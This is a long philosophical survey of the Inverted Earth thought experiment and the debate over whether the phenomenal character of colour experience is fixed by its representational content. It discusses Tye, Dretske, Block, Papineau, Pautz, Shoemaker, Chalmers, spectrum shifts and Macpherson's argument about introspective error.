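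Tye's account again appeals to evolution. Bartlett describes the 2000 theory as a mixture of causal covariation and history, and Jason Ford (2011) criticises the historical part in *Tye-dyed teleology and the inverted spectrum*. Tye needs a principled reason to say that people with inverted colour vision see colours wrongly and everyone else sees them rightly, so he appeals to what colour vision evolved to do. Ford replies that, in the inverted spectrum case, the two kinds of vision produce exactly the same behaviour. An animal with inverted vision would find as much fruit and escape as many predators as its neighbours, so natural selection could not favour either kind. Ford concludes that no biologically acceptable notion of function can support the distinction Tye needs.

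Tye could answer that functions depend on what selection actually favoured, not on what would have worked equally well. Colour vision won out over colour blindness in our ancestors through a particular state that occurred in the presence of red things. An inverted mutant born tomorrow would depart from that design even if his own vision served him just as well. This seems right for a lone mutant, but it doesn't help with a species in which half the animals have always had one kind of vision and half the other. Both designs then have the same record of success, and on Ford's argument neither half can be the one that sees colours wrongly. Tye could say that each half sees colours correctly in its own way, as Bain says of Norm and Len, but he would then have to give up the idea that inverted vision is always a mistake.

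### Populations that evolved with such eyes

According to Dretske and Tye, moving one person to Inverted Earth doesn't change the content of her experience. In another version of the case, a human-like species evolved there with inverting corneas like Len's, and one of its members stands next to the traveller, looking at the yellow sky. The same light reaches their retinas, and their brains are in the same state. But nothing interferes with his vision, and his ancestors' eyes evolved under that sky. On both theories, his experience represents yellow and hers represents blue. If character is content, their experiences of the sky differ as much as the experiences someone on Earth has when looking at a banana and at a clear sky.

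Norm and Len are the reverse of this pair. When they look at the red cube, their brains are in different states but their experiences have the same content, so a strong representationalist has to say that the cube looks the same to both. Together, the two pairs imply that a certain brain state is neither necessary nor sufficient for an experience with a certain feel, even among creatures whose brains are otherwise alike. Dretske's and Tye's theories agree with common sense about the traveller, but only because she is a newcomer.

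The traveller's family could eventually become such a population. Suppose she and her fellow settlers have inverting corneas that their children inherit, and their descendants stay on Inverted Earth. A part of the body that evolved for one purpose can come to serve another, and Dretske's theory should allow the same for a visual state. After enough generations of selection under yellow skies, the state that once had the function of indicating blue will have the function of indicating yellow. The sky looked blue to the settlers and will look yellow to their remote descendants, although the relevant processes in their brains are the same. For some generations in between, the function must be indeterminate. What these generations see throughout their lives is then as puzzling as what the traveller sees midway through hers.

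Still, no one in these examples has had both of the experiences that supposedly differ. The traveller could say that the sky looks the same as it always did, but nobody can say that it looks the same to her as to the native beside her. Anyone who argues that it must, because their brains are alike, is assuming that character is narrow, which Dretske openly denies.

### Two tomatoes at once

One variant of Inverted Earth avoids both this difficulty and the dispute about memory by giving one person experiences with two different contents at the same time. In this variant, people have a second pair of eyes in the back of their heads. Each pair belongs to a complete visual system that could work on its own, and together they produce something like a split screen, with the front view on the left and the rear view on the right. A red tomato looks the same through either pair.

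A four-eyed traveller has inverting lenses put in her front eyes. The day before she leaves for Inverted Earth, surgeons seal her back eyes shut. She lives there for decades, and on the typical-cause theory the experiences she has through her front eyes come to represent the true colours of things around her. One day, while she is looking at a green tomato, a surgeon behind her unseals her back eyes and holds up a red tomato from Earth. The two shades are exact complements, and the lenses invert only the one in front, so the tomatoes look exactly alike to her. Through her front eyes, she now represents the tomato in front of her as green. Through her back eyes, she represents the tomato behind her as red, because red things regularly caused that experience on Earth and she has not used those eyes since.

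The argument then relies on the principle that if a normal person looks at two objects and can't see that they differ in colour, the colour experiences they cause in her can't be *dramatically* different in feel. If they were, she could use the difference to work out that the objects had different colours. The four-eyed traveller can't see that the two tomatoes differ in colour, though she may know it because she remembers the lenses and knows where each tomato came from. So her two experiences don't differ dramatically in feel. Yet one represents red and the other green, so if character is content, they should feel as different as seeing a red tomato and seeing a green lawn.

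A typical-cause theorist explained away the original traveller's report by saying that her memories had changed along with her perceptions. That reply fails for the traveller with front and back eyes, because she isn't comparing the present with the past. The theorist also can't easily say that the tomatoes look different to her and that she can therefore tell them apart, because her ability to sort them depends on her nervous system, where the signals from the front and back eyes match. A change in what usually causes a signal doesn't undo the effect of the lenses.

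A critic of the argument has a better chance of resisting the claim about content. Perhaps the front and back systems produce the same type of state, and that type represents whatever usually causes it in either system. After decades on Inverted Earth, the usual cause could be green things, so both experiences would represent green. The argument's defender replies that the systems are distinct and have different causal histories, so their states should count as different types. But the traveller can compare the two halves of her split screen, which suggests that some part of her brain treats signals from the two systems as interchangeable. A theorist could reasonably take this as a reason to assign both states the same content. The typical-cause theory, as its defenders usually state it, doesn't settle how finely to divide states into types, so the example challenges the theory but doesn't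 quite refute it.

The variant can be adapted to the teleological theory. Instead of lenses and surgery, a mutation inverts the front eyes and seals the back ones, and the traveller's descendants inherit both changes. After many generations on Inverted Earth, selection has given the states of the front system the function of indicating the colours there. The back eyes have never been open on that planet, so the states of the back system keep the functions they had on Earth. When a surgeon opens a descendant's back eyes and holds up a red tomato, the descendant too will have two experiences that represent different colours but feel the same to him.

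This version is less secure. In the original telling, the descendant lives only six generations after the traveller, which is not long for selection to redesign a visual system. Adding more generations makes the redesign more believable, but makes it less believable that the sealed eyes keep their old function. An organ that has been useless for thousands of years arguably no longer has a function. In that case the descendant's experience of the red tomato would have no colour content, and Dretske would have to say that it has no colour character either. That conclusion is unattractive, because the man is looking at two tomatoes and can't see any difference between their colours.

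The same argument applies to any externalist theory, since every such theory allows some difference outside the head to change what an experience represents. If two visual systems in one head can differ in that way while sending the same signals, their owner will be unable to distinguish things that she represents very differently. An externalist representationalist must either show that his theory rules out such a creature or accept that experiences as different as those of red and green can occur side by side without their subject being able to tell them apart.

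### Tye's later view

Tye used to identify phenomenal character with the property of representing something, but in *Consciousness Revisited* (2009) he identified it with the qualities that an experience represents. He writes that "the phenomenal character of the experience of red just is red" (quoted in Speaks, *Is Phenomenal Character Out There in the World?*, 2015). Redness is a property of tomatoes, so on this view phenomenal character is literally out in the world.

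Tye reached this view by arguing from transparency. When people introspect, he argues, the only qualities they are aware of are those that their experience represents external things as having. But they are also aware of phenomenal character, so it must be one of those qualities. Ordinary representationalism can't accommodate this, because nobody's experience attributes the property of *representing* red to a tomato.

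Speaks tests the view with his red pen. If redness is the phenomenal character of the experience of red, then the pen has that character, so there must be something it is like to be the pen. Tye replies that an experience has a phenomenal character by representing it, much as the word "red" has a meaning without being red, and the pen represents nothing. He adds that there is something it is like to *undergo* an experience, but nothing it is like to *be* one.

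Speaks accepts that these replies avoid implying that the pen is conscious, but he thinks they also show that Tye's view is not new. On Tye's account, what it is like for a person to see the pen depends on which qualities her experience represents, which is what representationalists had already said. Speaks introduces the term "schmenomenal character" for whatever property of an experience determines what it is like for the person who has it. Tye has to agree that experiences have schmenomenal characters and that these consist in representing certain qualities, so he has only applied the old name, "phenomenal character", to something else. Standard representationalists can also accept everything Tye says if they read "phenomenal character" as "quality that the experience represents".

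A real disagreement is about more than a word. For example, someone who believes that pain is the firing of certain nerve fibres disagrees with a dualist, who says that pain is a mental property and the firing of the fibres is not. Speaks can't find a similar pair of claims on which Tye and the standard representationalist differ. He recommends that philosophers begin with what it is like to be a conscious subject, because they understand this independently of any theory, whereas "phenomenal character" is a technical term that theorists can attach to different things.

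His diagnosis seems right, so the later view does not weaken the argument from Inverted Earth. If phenomenal character is the colour that an experience represents, then a change from representing blue to representing yellow is a change of character. But Block's argument is about what it is like for the traveller to look at the sky, and he can ask his question in those terms. Tye still needs a theory of which colour her experience represents after 50 years to answer it, including an account of interference that covers both Len and the swamp duplicate.

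According to Speaks, Tye's 2009 book still held that experiences with the same content must have the same character, but Tye later gave up that claim too. He returned to the role of history in an essay for *Blockheads!* (2019), a collection on Block's philosophy, and Block replied to the essay in *Fading Qualia*. In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Tye argues that one ingredient of consciousness has no borderline cases and could not have emerged gradually, and he attributes this ingredient to the fundamental particles of physics. He still uses representation to explain why one experience feels different from another, but no longer to explain why there is any experience at all.

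## If content shifts and experience does not, what makes experience feel as it does?

Dretske and Tye think the sky looks the same to the traveller because her experience still represents blue. Suppose instead that Block is right: at 65 her experience represents yellow but feels as it did when it represented blue. Then something about her experience other than the colour it represents has stayed the same for 50 years. Block thinks it is a feature of the experience itself. Some representationalists think it is another kind of content, which doesn't depend on where she lives.

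### Paint and latex

A painter can use blue pigment to represent the colour of the sky. The pigment has properties of its own, such as its chemical make-up, that nobody would attribute to the sky. Harman had said that people are never aware of anything like pigment in their own experience. Block disagrees, and uses "mental paint" for a feature of experience that does the representing without being what the experience represents. The same pigment could represent deep water on a map, and in Block's view the traveller's mental paint likewise stays the same while the colour it represents changes from blue to yellow.

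"Mental latex", the other term in the title of Block's 1996 paper, refers to features of experience that represent nothing. Inverted Earth is not an argument for mental latex, because the feature that stays constant there always represents some colour. The traveller's case concerns mental paint instead. Bodily sensations are more likely to involve latex. A pain may indicate an injury to the foot, but its awfulness may be something more than that. Block returned to the subject in *Mental Paint* (2003).

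In *Attention and Mental Paint*, Block (2010) asks how consciously seeing red differs from consciously seeing green. A representationalist answers that one experience represents red and the other green, but unconscious perceptions of the two colours differ in that way too. Block holds that the conscious experiences also differ in their mental paint, which he thinks may be a biological property of the brain. If it is, the sky feels the same to the traveller at 65 because her brain responds to it in the same way. That gives us a place to look for an explanation, but it doesn't yet explain why the response feels like seeing blue rather than yellow.

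Block also has an argument for mental paint that doesn't rely on Inverted Earth. If someone keeps her eyes still and moves only her attention, a patch can look bigger, more vivid or higher in contrast. Block argues that neither way of seeing the patch is an illusion. He compares this with loudness, since sounds of the same intensity can seem more or less loud depending on their frequency and duration, and nobody concludes that people are mishearing them. If the patch hasn't changed and she sees it accurately both times, the difference can't be in what she sees. A representationalist might reply that each experience represents a range of sizes, wide enough for both to be accurate. Block answers that the patch would then look indefinite in size, and it doesn't. The argument depends heavily on his claim that neither experience is an illusion. People often misjudge sizes slightly, and a representationalist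 could say that this is another such mistake.

### Can anyone name a quale?

Block thinks that what it is like to see red things may differ a good deal among people with normal colour vision. If "red" were a word for a quale, its meaning would then vary from person to person, which he finds very implausible. So, as Bain explains, when someone says that a tomato looks red, Block takes her to be reporting the colour that her experience represents. In 1996 he concluded that phenomenal character is "not expressible in English". People can still use "This looks the same way as that" in one sense to compare how two experiences feel. The traveller can say in this sense that the sky looks the way it always has, though she has no public word for the way it looks.

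Philosophers sometimes use invented words such as "red\*" for the quale that people normally have when they see red things. If there isn't one such quale, "red\*" doesn't refer to anything. Each person could use the word for her own quale instead, but she couldn't tell anyone else which quale she meant.

Bain objects that this makes phenomenal character strangely elusive, even though philosophers introduce it as something familiar that anyone can notice and report. If Block is right, a person who says that the sky looks blue to her hasn't reported the phenomenal character of her experience. A representationalist can say that she has, because he thinks that this character is the colour content she describes.

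Bain also doubts that people could learn about their qualia through ordinary introspection. He favours an account from the British philosopher Gareth Evans, on which a person finds out what colour something looks to her by looking at the object, not by examining her own mind. She asks what colour she would judge it to be if she had only her eyes to go on, then puts "It looks to me as though" in front of the answer. At 65, the traveller learns by this method that the sky looks "blue", by which she means yellow. She learns only about the content of her experience, and Block holds that the content has changed while the feel has stayed the same. He therefore needs another account of how she knows that the feel is the same.

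Bain's last complaint is that if people tell colours apart only by their qualia, the content of their experiences makes no difference to what they notice. Yet people seem to learn which colour green is by seeing green things. Bain doubts they could learn this from an experience whose noticeable features are only contingently connected with green.

I think the first complaint is the least serious, since a quality can be familiar without having a name. Many people would recognise the smell of their grandparents' house but couldn't describe it to a stranger. The same example suggests that people can sometimes recognise a quality without using Evans's procedure, though it doesn't explain how. The complaint about content is harder to answer. Block could say that people learn which colour green is the way they learn which metal gold is, from an appearance that usually goes with it. But he then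 has to say that most people are wrong about what they see when they look at a lawn, because they would say they see what green is like, and not just a reliable sign of it.

One compromise is that content fixes some of the character of colour experience and qualia account for the rest. Bain illustrates it with a case adapted from Christopher Peacocke, in which someone looks at a sheet of white paper, then a sheet of green paper, then the white paper through red glass. All three experiences feel different. Perhaps the first two differ in content, while the first and third represent the same white paper and differ only in their qualia. But if Block's premises are true, Inverted Earth rules out this compromise. The traveller's experiences of the sky and the banana in Macpherson's comparison have the same colour content, so content contributes nothing to the difference in how they feel.

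### What "looks blue" means on Inverted Earth

Bernier (2000), in *Fonctionnalisme et similarité phénoménale*, argues that Block's separation of feel from content is incoherent. In his version of the story, the traveller speaks French and the inhabitants of Inverted Earth speak Inverted French. After many years there, the traveller looks up and says that the sky looks the same colour to him as it used to, and that it looks blue. Bernier thinks readers accept that the experience feels the same only because they can imagine being in the traveller's place and saying both things truly, so he asks what the traveller's words mean.

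"Looks the same colour as" means the same in both languages. Speakers of French and Inverted French would agree about which objects match, whatever they called the colours. But on a simple reading the traveller's comparison is false, because one sky is blue and the other is yellow. To make it true, Bernier adds a condition about lenses. If someone sees both objects in the same way, they look the same colour to him when their colours match. If he sees only one of them through inverting lenses, they look the same colour when their colours are complementary. Bernier then uses this relation to define "looks blue". Leaving out a clause about lemons, his definitions are:

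- In French, a thing looks blue if it looks the same colour as Earth's sky looks without lenses.
- In Inverted French, a thing "looks blue" if it looks the same colour as Inverted Earth's sky looks without lenses.

The traveller is looking at a yellow sky through lenses, so it looks to him as Earth's sky did without them. His statement that the sky looks blue is true in French and false in Inverted French. But according to Bernier, Block thinks the content has shifted because the traveller now speaks Inverted French. If he does, one of the statements that made the case convincing is false. If he still speaks French, Block loses his reason for saying that the content has shifted.

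Block can avoid this objection by distinguishing two meanings of "looks". When the traveller says that the sky "looks blue", he is reporting the colour his experience represents. In Inverted French "blue" means yellow, and the statement is true. When he says that the sky looks the way it used to, he is reporting how the experience feels, which is also true. Bernier insists that the traveller means to use "looks blue" in a single sense throughout his life, the French one. But Block doesn't need that sentence to support the claim that the feel is the same, because the comparison with the past is enough. He can also argue for the shift in content without appealing to language, because yellow things now regularly cause the experience.

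So the charge of incoherence fails, but Bernier is partly right. "It looks blue, just as it always did" sounds like a single observation, which is part of why Block's case is so persuasive. On Block's own account, though, the traveller reports content in the first half of the sentence and feel in the second, and the content has changed since he last said it on Earth.

### Burge and Papineau

Burge thinks that content is wide, but he doesn't conclude from this that character is wide too. His theory of perception is also externalist, as the introduction to Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014), *Interview With Tyler Burge*, explains. *Mental Paint* and Burge's reply to it appeared in the same collection of essays on his philosophy. Neither Burge nor Block thinks that the feel of an experience reduces to what it represents, but they disagree about what follows. Block hopes for a biological account of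 feel and counts Burge among the dualists.

The philosopher David Papineau goes further than Block. Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, says that Block adds qualitative features to an experience that is also partly a relation to the world. In Papineau's view "it's all paint". A conscious experience is an intrinsic state of a person, and nothing about its nature connects it with any particular colour or object. It represents things only in the way a sentence does. The marks in "Elvis once visited Paris" could have meant something else, or nothing. Likewise, the traveller's experience of the sky represents what it does because of its regular connections with her surroundings, and it would feel the same if those connections were different. Papineau can therefore easily accept both of Block's premises.

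Block's and Papineau's positions seem to differ little on colour. According to Bain, Block also thinks that any colour experience could keep its feel while having no content. Papineau mainly adds arguments that this is true of experience in general.

One of these arguments starts from the fact that a conscious experience is a concrete event, which happens at a particular time and has causes and effects. Papineau says that to represent something is to stand in a relation to an abstract condition, which may never obtain. When the woman hallucinates a tomato, for example, her experience represents a tomato that isn't there. A relation of that kind can't cause anything, so having a conscious experience can't consist in representing. Alex Byrne objected that abstract things do seem to play a part in causal explanations, as the number three does when three explosions cause three noises. Papineau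 (2023), in *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne*, replies that the number doesn't cause anything. The noises happen because there was an explosion, and another, and another, and no more.

That seems right about numbers, but the argument may also rule out causes that people ordinarily accept. They say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain, though her belief is about rain that may never fall. Papineau can reply that what moved her was the state in her head that carries this content. But a representationalist can say something similar about experience, for example that its representational properties are causes because they depend on physical ones. Adam Pautz, an American philosopher who defends representationalism, gives a reply like this. Papineau rejects it because he thinks that relations to abstract things can't be causes.

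Papineau has a better answer to Harman's argument that people find no mental paint when they introspect. He replies that if an experience is nothing but paint, there is nothing else in it for attention to move away from. Introspecting is thinking about an experience, and we shouldn't expect an experience to change because someone starts thinking about it. Harman's observation is therefore what we should expect if Papineau's view is right, so it can't count against that view.

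Papineau's account of introspection also resembles the one Bain takes from Evans. Papineau thinks that people usually identify their experiences by the beliefs those experiences incline them to form. This plausibly explains how the woman knows she is experiencing something red, but it doesn't work for the traveller. Her experience of the sky inclines her to believe that it is blue when she is 15 and yellow when she is 65. If she identified her experiences only by these beliefs, she would have no grounds for saying that they feel the same. Papineau, like Block, therefore needs a more direct way for her to know how her experiences feel.

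Byrne raises a different problem, about seeing two things of the same colour. Papineau calls the sensory quality of seeing yellow "yellow\*" and takes it to be a property of the person, not of any object. Someone who sees a yellow banana beside a yellow lemon sees two yellow things, but there is only one person to be yellow\*. Papineau answers that the person has a single complex property, with parts that correspond to the banana, the lemon and their arrangement. This is less strange than it sounds, since a representationalist also has to say that one person has the complex property of representing a banana next to a lemon. But Papineau still has to explain how an experience could seem spatially arranged if its nature involves no spatial properties, and this is harder for him to explain than colour.

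### Content that survives the journey

Representationalists who accept that the sky still feels the same to the traveller can look for something in her experience that is both representational and narrow. In 1998 Georges Rey proposed that the feel of a sensation is the narrow content of certain sensory symbols that the brain uses in its computations. Philosophers often explain narrow content by comparing it with the word "I", which refers to different people when different people use it but always follows the same rule, that it refers to whoever is speaking. Similarly, the traveller's brain state might have a rule by which it represents blue in someone settled on Earth and yellow in someone settled on Inverted Earth. The rule is the same in both places, so if the feel depends on the rule, the feel stays the same too.

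A rule isn't accurate or inaccurate by itself, but once the traveller's surroundings are specified, her experience is accurate on Earth, inaccurate on her first morning away and accurate again at 65. However, a rule doesn't seem able to make the sky look *blue*. When she looks up, she seems to see a quality spread across the sky, not a rule for working out which quality her experience represents. The proposal must also explain what gives the symbol its narrow content. If the symbol's role in the brain's processing does, the proposal is close to short-arm functionalism and faces the old question of whether two colour experiences could be swapped while their internal roles stayed the same.

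David Chalmers (2004) suggested a content that people might find easier to recognise. Gottlob Frege, the German logician, distinguished what a phrase refers to from the way in which it presents it. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but present it differently. Chalmers thinks that experiences also have contents of both sorts. The traveller's experience of the sky attributes a colour to it, and does so by way of a condition, which is roughly:

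> The sky has the property that normally causes experiences that feel like this.

This condition stays the same, but the property that meets it changes from blue on Earth to yellow after enough years on Inverted Earth. As with Rey's proposal, the experience is accurate on Earth and at 65, but inaccurate on the first morning, when blue things are still its normal cause.

The condition mentions how the experience feels, so it can't explain why the experience feels that way. Chalmers, another philosopher whom Block describes as a dualist, can accept this because he wasn't trying to reduce feel to content. But the hope of such a reduction was one of the main attractions of representationalism, and this version doesn't offer it. The condition also seems too complicated. The sky seems blue to a child who looks up, but it doesn't seem to her to have the property of normally causing a certain experience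 in her.

Sydney Shoemaker looked for the constant content among the properties of the sky itself. He thought that a visual experience represents both an object's colour and an appearance property, which the object has because it produces, or tends to produce, experiences with a certain feel in a certain kind of viewer. The sky on Earth is blue and produces feeling A in the traveller. The sky on Inverted Earth is yellow, but through her lenses it also produces feeling A, so it has the same appearance property for her. Her experience represents that property correctly on both planets, even on the first morning, when it is wrong about the colour. A native standing next to her without lenses sees the sky as having a different appearance property, and he is also right, because the sky can have both.

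This is the neatest of the proposals, because the feel of an experience always goes with something that the experience accurately represents. It has two drawbacks. First, appearance properties depend on how experiences feel, so Shoemaker needs qualia to explain them, and his position differs less from Block's than it first appears. Second, a clear sky seems to have one colour, and nobody looking at it also notices a second property that could vary independently of the colour. Shoemaker could say that people see the colour by seeing the appearance property, but then it is odd that they have never had a name for the property they see first.

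Pautz keeps the content simple by making it narrow. He thinks the brain's internal processing does much to shape how things look. He uses this against naive realism, but he also rejects Block and Papineau's view that experiences are purely inner states. He thinks any correct definition of the experience of a round orange moving to the right has to mention being round and moving to the right. A brain in a vat could have that experience even if it had never had contact with round things. So, in Pautz's view, an experience represents properties because of what goes on in the brain, regardless of what usually causes the experience.

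On this view, the traveller's experience of the sky represents blue all her life, because her brain does the same thing all her life. Pautz therefore has to deny Block's first premise as a claim about vision, as Dretske does, but without appealing to her ancestors. If the sky of Inverted Earth is yellow in the same sense in which her experience represents it as blue, she has been wrong about its colour for 50 years. An internalist could avoid singling her out by denying that anything has the colours that people's experiences represent. In that case, the natives of Inverted Earth and everyone on Earth are also wrong about the colour of their skies.

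If a connection with blue things doesn't make a brain state represent blue, what does? As Papineau reports his position, Pautz thinks nothing further explains this, because people stand in a basic relation to the properties they experience. On this view, we may learn which brain states go with which properties, but not why. Papineau grants that the view is coherent but calls it "a kind of magic". The description is unkind, but the missing explanation is a real drawback. Papineau's own view leaves something similar unexplained, since he can't say why a brain state has its particular feel. Pautz leaves one more thing unexplained than Papineau does, but he can explain why seeing an orange seems to involve roundness.

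| Proposal | Content that stays the same | Colour represented at 65 | Accurate at 65? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rey | A rule from surroundings to colours | Yellow | Yes | A rule isn't a way for the sky to look |
| Chalmers | "What normally causes experiences that feel like this" | Yellow | Yes | It takes the feel for granted |
| Shoemaker | An appearance property | Yellow | Yes | The sky seems to have one colour and nothing besides |
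| Pautz | Blue | Blue | No, if the sky really is yellow | Nothing explains why the brain state represents blue |

The traveller's story gives no reason to prefer one of these proposals to another, or to mental paint, because their defenders all agree that the sky feels the same to her. But three of the four support Block more than they oppose him, because Rey, Chalmers and Shoemaker all allow that the colour she represents can change while the feel stays the same. They have therefore given up the original idea that the feel of seeing blue consists in representing blue.

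### Where people see pure green

Block has also tried to argue without science fiction. In 1968, Leo Hurvich and his colleagues looked for the wavelength that 50 people saw as unique green, a green with no trace of blue or yellow. The answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light of 505 nanometres looks slightly yellowish to someone whose unique green is near the lower end of this range and slightly bluish to someone whose unique green is near the upper end. People also choose different mixtures of red and green light to match a yellow or orange light in an instrument called an anomaloscope, and men's mixtures tend to differ from women's.

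*Jack and Jill have shifted spectra* (Block, 1999) argues that people of different genders, races and ages probably have colour experiences that are shifted relative to one another. A shift is much less dramatic than an inversion, but Block thinks it can support some of the same conclusions. *Intentionalism, spectrum shifts, and the puzzle of true blue* (Speaks, 2009) sets out the reasoning. Suppose Jack and Jill see the same green chip in the same light, and it looks pure green to Jill and slightly bluish to Jack.

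1. The chip feels different to each of them.
2. Neither of them misperceives it.
3. The chip has one colour, which is the same for everybody.
4. Their experiences don't differ in what they represent about anything other than colour.
5. So their experiences have the same content and a different feel.

If this is right, Block has refuted even weak representationalism. His argument doesn't require lenses, a second planet or a 50-year wait, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or on whether the typical-cause theory is true.

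The anomaloscope is weaker evidence for the first step than unique green is. If two lights match for Jill and not for Jack, their eyes must respond differently to light, but we can't infer from this how either light looks to either of them. When Jack calls the chip bluish and Jill doesn't, they are at least describing how it looks to them.

Representationalists have challenged each of the next three steps. Mark Johnston and Jonathan Cohen think that colours are relative to perceivers, so the chip can be pure green for Jill and bluish for Jack. Shoemaker can say that the chip has a different appearance property for each of them. Tye, Byrne and David Hilbert think that at least one of them is wrong. Tye makes this easier to accept by distinguishing broad colours from fine shades. On his view, Jack and Jill both see correctly that the chip is green, but one of them is slightly wrong about the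 shade. This is unsurprising, because seeing exact shades correctly would not have helped our ancestors survive.

Cohen, writing with C. L. Hardin and Brian McLaughlin, replied that the disagreements aren't always about fine shades. As Speaks notes, the ranges in which people with normal vision locate unique green and unique blue overlap somewhat, so some of them must disagree about whether a thing is green or blue. Cohen also asks what could make one perceiver right and the other wrong. Byrne and Hilbert think the answer is easy. If the chip is in fact greenish blue, the person who sees it as greenish blue is right. This is a good account of what it means to be right, but it doesn't show how to find out which perceiver is right.

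Bain used a similar symmetry to argue that Norm and Len, whose species differ only in their corneas, see a red cube as having the same colour. He could add that the cube looks the same to both, because they say all the same things about it. He couldn't easily say this about Jack and Jill, who describe the chip differently. Real people like Jack and Jill are therefore a harder case for a strong representationalist than Norm and Len. The representationalist has to admit that the chip looks different to Jack and Jill, and then either say that one of them is wrong or make colour relative.

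This variation is still a weaker objection than Inverted Earth, because it is much easier to believe that many people are slightly wrong about shades of green than that the traveller has been wrong about almost every colour for 50 years. Jack and Jill's experiences differ in feel and, if Block is right, have the same content, so they don't show whether feel can stay the same while content changes. They also don't show whether character is wide or narrow, because Jack and Jill have different eyes and brains. The variation counts against functionalism only if Block can show that their experiences play the same functional role, but the evidence that the experiences feel different is that Jack and Jill react differently to the chip.

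Speaks finds a difficulty here for Block himself. Jack says that the chip looks slightly bluish, and Jill says that it doesn't. On the face of it, his experience represents the chip as bluish and hers does not, so their contents differ after all. Block can't reply that "bluish" is Jack's word for a quale, because he thinks that public colour words don't express qualia. He does allow people to compare how their experiences feel, so he could say Jack means that the chip looks to him a little the way blue things do. But Jack would probably be surprised to hear that this is all he meant, because he thought he was describing the chip.

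## Does the traveller still know what her own experience is like?

When the traveller says at 65 that the sky looks blue, she is describing her current experience. She may be wrong about the sky, and if Tye's first reply to Block is right, she is also wrong about how the sky looked to her as a girl. It would be stranger if she were wrong about how it looks to her now. Most people think they can tell what colour something looks even when they can't tell what colour it is. If a theory implies that the traveller has lost this ability, that counts heavily against it.

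### Two shifts, four positions

Bain sorts the possible answers to Block by whether the colour content shifts in the traveller's visual experiences, and whether it shifts in the thoughts she expresses with words like "red" and "blue". Bain takes "The sky looks blue to her" to mean that her experience represents the sky as blue. On that reading, we can work out which of her remarks at 65 are true.

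| What has shifted | Her experience of the sky represents | By "blue" she means | "The sky is blue" | "The sky looks blue to me" | "It looks the same colour as it did on Earth" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and thought | Yellow | Yellow | True | True | False |
| Experience only | Yellow | Blue | False | False | False |
| Thought only | Blue | Yellow | True | False | True |
| Neither | Blue | Blue | False | True | True |

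Her remark about how the sky looks is true whenever her experience and her thoughts match in content, whether or not they have shifted. Block thinks both have shifted, and Tye initially thought so too. Dretske thinks only her thoughts have shifted, a view Tye later adopted, and Bain notes that Lycan's 1996 book doesn't rule it out. If only her experience has shifted, all three remarks are false.

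The false entry in the first row matters less to Block, who thinks the traveller is still right that the two experiences feel the same. A representationalist who accepts both shifts has to say she is wrong about the feel as well.

### Right about the sky, wrong about how it looks

Macpherson directs her main argument at the position in the third row. On her first morning, the traveller says that the sky looks blue, and she seems to know how it looks to her. Its looking blue also explains why she mistakenly thinks it is blue. In Macpherson's version, she says the same thing forty years later. According to Dretske and Tye, her experience still represents blue, but by "blue" she now means yellow, so she believes that the sky looks yellow to her when it actually looks blue.

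The traveller makes the same kind of mistake about everything else. Bananas on Inverted Earth are blue but look yellow through her lenses. She says they look "yellow", which now means that they look blue. Macpherson objects that the traveller's error is radical, by which she means gross and systematic. She doesn't claim that people are never wrong about their own experiences.

Evans's account of introspection shows how the error would arise. Going by sight alone, the traveller judges that the sky is "blue", meaning yellow, and concludes that it looks yellow. This method gives the right answer only if her visual judgements have the same content as the experiences that prompt them. In Dretske's and Tye's theories, the contents now differ. The man with the slow watch could look at the hands again to find out what it showed, but when the traveller looks at the sky again, she has only her shifted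 concepts to describe what she finds.

Tye could answer that the traveller has a second set of colour concepts, reserved for experience, which didn't shift with the rest, but only by contradicting his own account of introspection. He says that when he thinks about his experience of a shade of red, he uses the same concepts as when he simply looks hard at a red object. Macpherson agrees that people don't have two sets. Bain adds that giving up representationalism wouldn't help, because even if the feel of an experience were distinct from its content, it would be implausible that the traveller didn't know what colour the sky looked to her.

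### "The way blue things usually look to me"

Macpherson considers a way to avoid this problem. Perhaps someone who says that the sky looks blue means only that her experience is like the ones that blue things typically cause in her. When the traveller says this at 65, she would then mean that her experience of the sky is like the ones that *yellow* things typically cause in her. That is true, because yellow things have been causing such experiences in her for 50 years.

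In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, Chalmers (2003) distinguishes several concepts that a person might apply to her experience, and the escape works for only one of them. She can think of a feel as the one that red things typically cause in her, or as the one that they typically cause in normal members of her community. Suppose the traveller uses the community concept. Her remark is then false on Dretske's and Tye's theories, because natives without lenses see the yellow sky as yellow and she doesn't.

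Chalmers thinks people can also conceive of a feel directly, by what it is like to have it. He uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has only seen black, white and grey. When she finally sees something red, she learns that red things typically cause experiences like *this* in her. Chalmers argues that this is a real discovery, so her concept of "experiences like this" can't be the concept of experiences that red things typically cause. His argument assumes that concepts of feel don't reduce to physical or functional ones, which some representationalists deny.

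If the traveller has a concept of this kind, she can think truly that the sky looks like *that* while wrongly believing that it looks yellow. She would be like someone who recognises the morning star but doesn't realise it is the evening star. This makes her error less bizarre, since she still has some understanding of what her experience is like. But she would still be wrong about which colour it presents to her, and a strong representationalist thinks the colour it presents is all there is to what it is like.

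### The room of changing colours

Macpherson tries to rule out this escape with another thought experiment. A person grows up on Earth and then moves into a room where everything cycles quickly through the colours of the rainbow. A succession of lenses in front of her eyes cancels every change, so a ripe tomato goes on looking red, whereas the occupant of the room Block imagined saw the colours change. She lives alone, but a radio link keeps her in contact with other English speakers, so she remains part of their language community.

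When someone asks the person in the room over the radio how the tomato looks, she says that it looks red, and we naturally believe her. Suppose she means only that she is having the type of experience that red things typically cause in her. After enough years in the room this will be false, because things of every colour will have caused that experience equally often. So the comparison that explained how the traveller could be right about her experience implies that the person in the room is radically wrong about hers.

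A defender of the escape could change the comparison, so that "looks red" means "is like the experiences that red things would cause in me without lenses". This would make the remark from the room true. But when the traveller says that the sky looks "blue", she would mean that her experience is like those that yellow things would cause in her without lenses. That is false, because blue things would cause that experience in her without lenses.

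Alternatively, the defender could deny that the person in the room still means red by "red". Perhaps a colour word refers to whatever typically causes the experiences that local people describe with it. The only local person is the one in the room, so each of her colour words would refer to the same thing, being red or orange or yellow or any other colour of the rainbow. If she said that a tomato looked "red" and a plum looked "blue", she would be attributing the same colour to both, yet they plainly look different to her. Perhaps, instead, the experiences she describes with each word have no typical cause, and so her words mean nothing. Macpherson finds this implausible because the person uses the words so consistently, but she admits that this objection isn't decisive.

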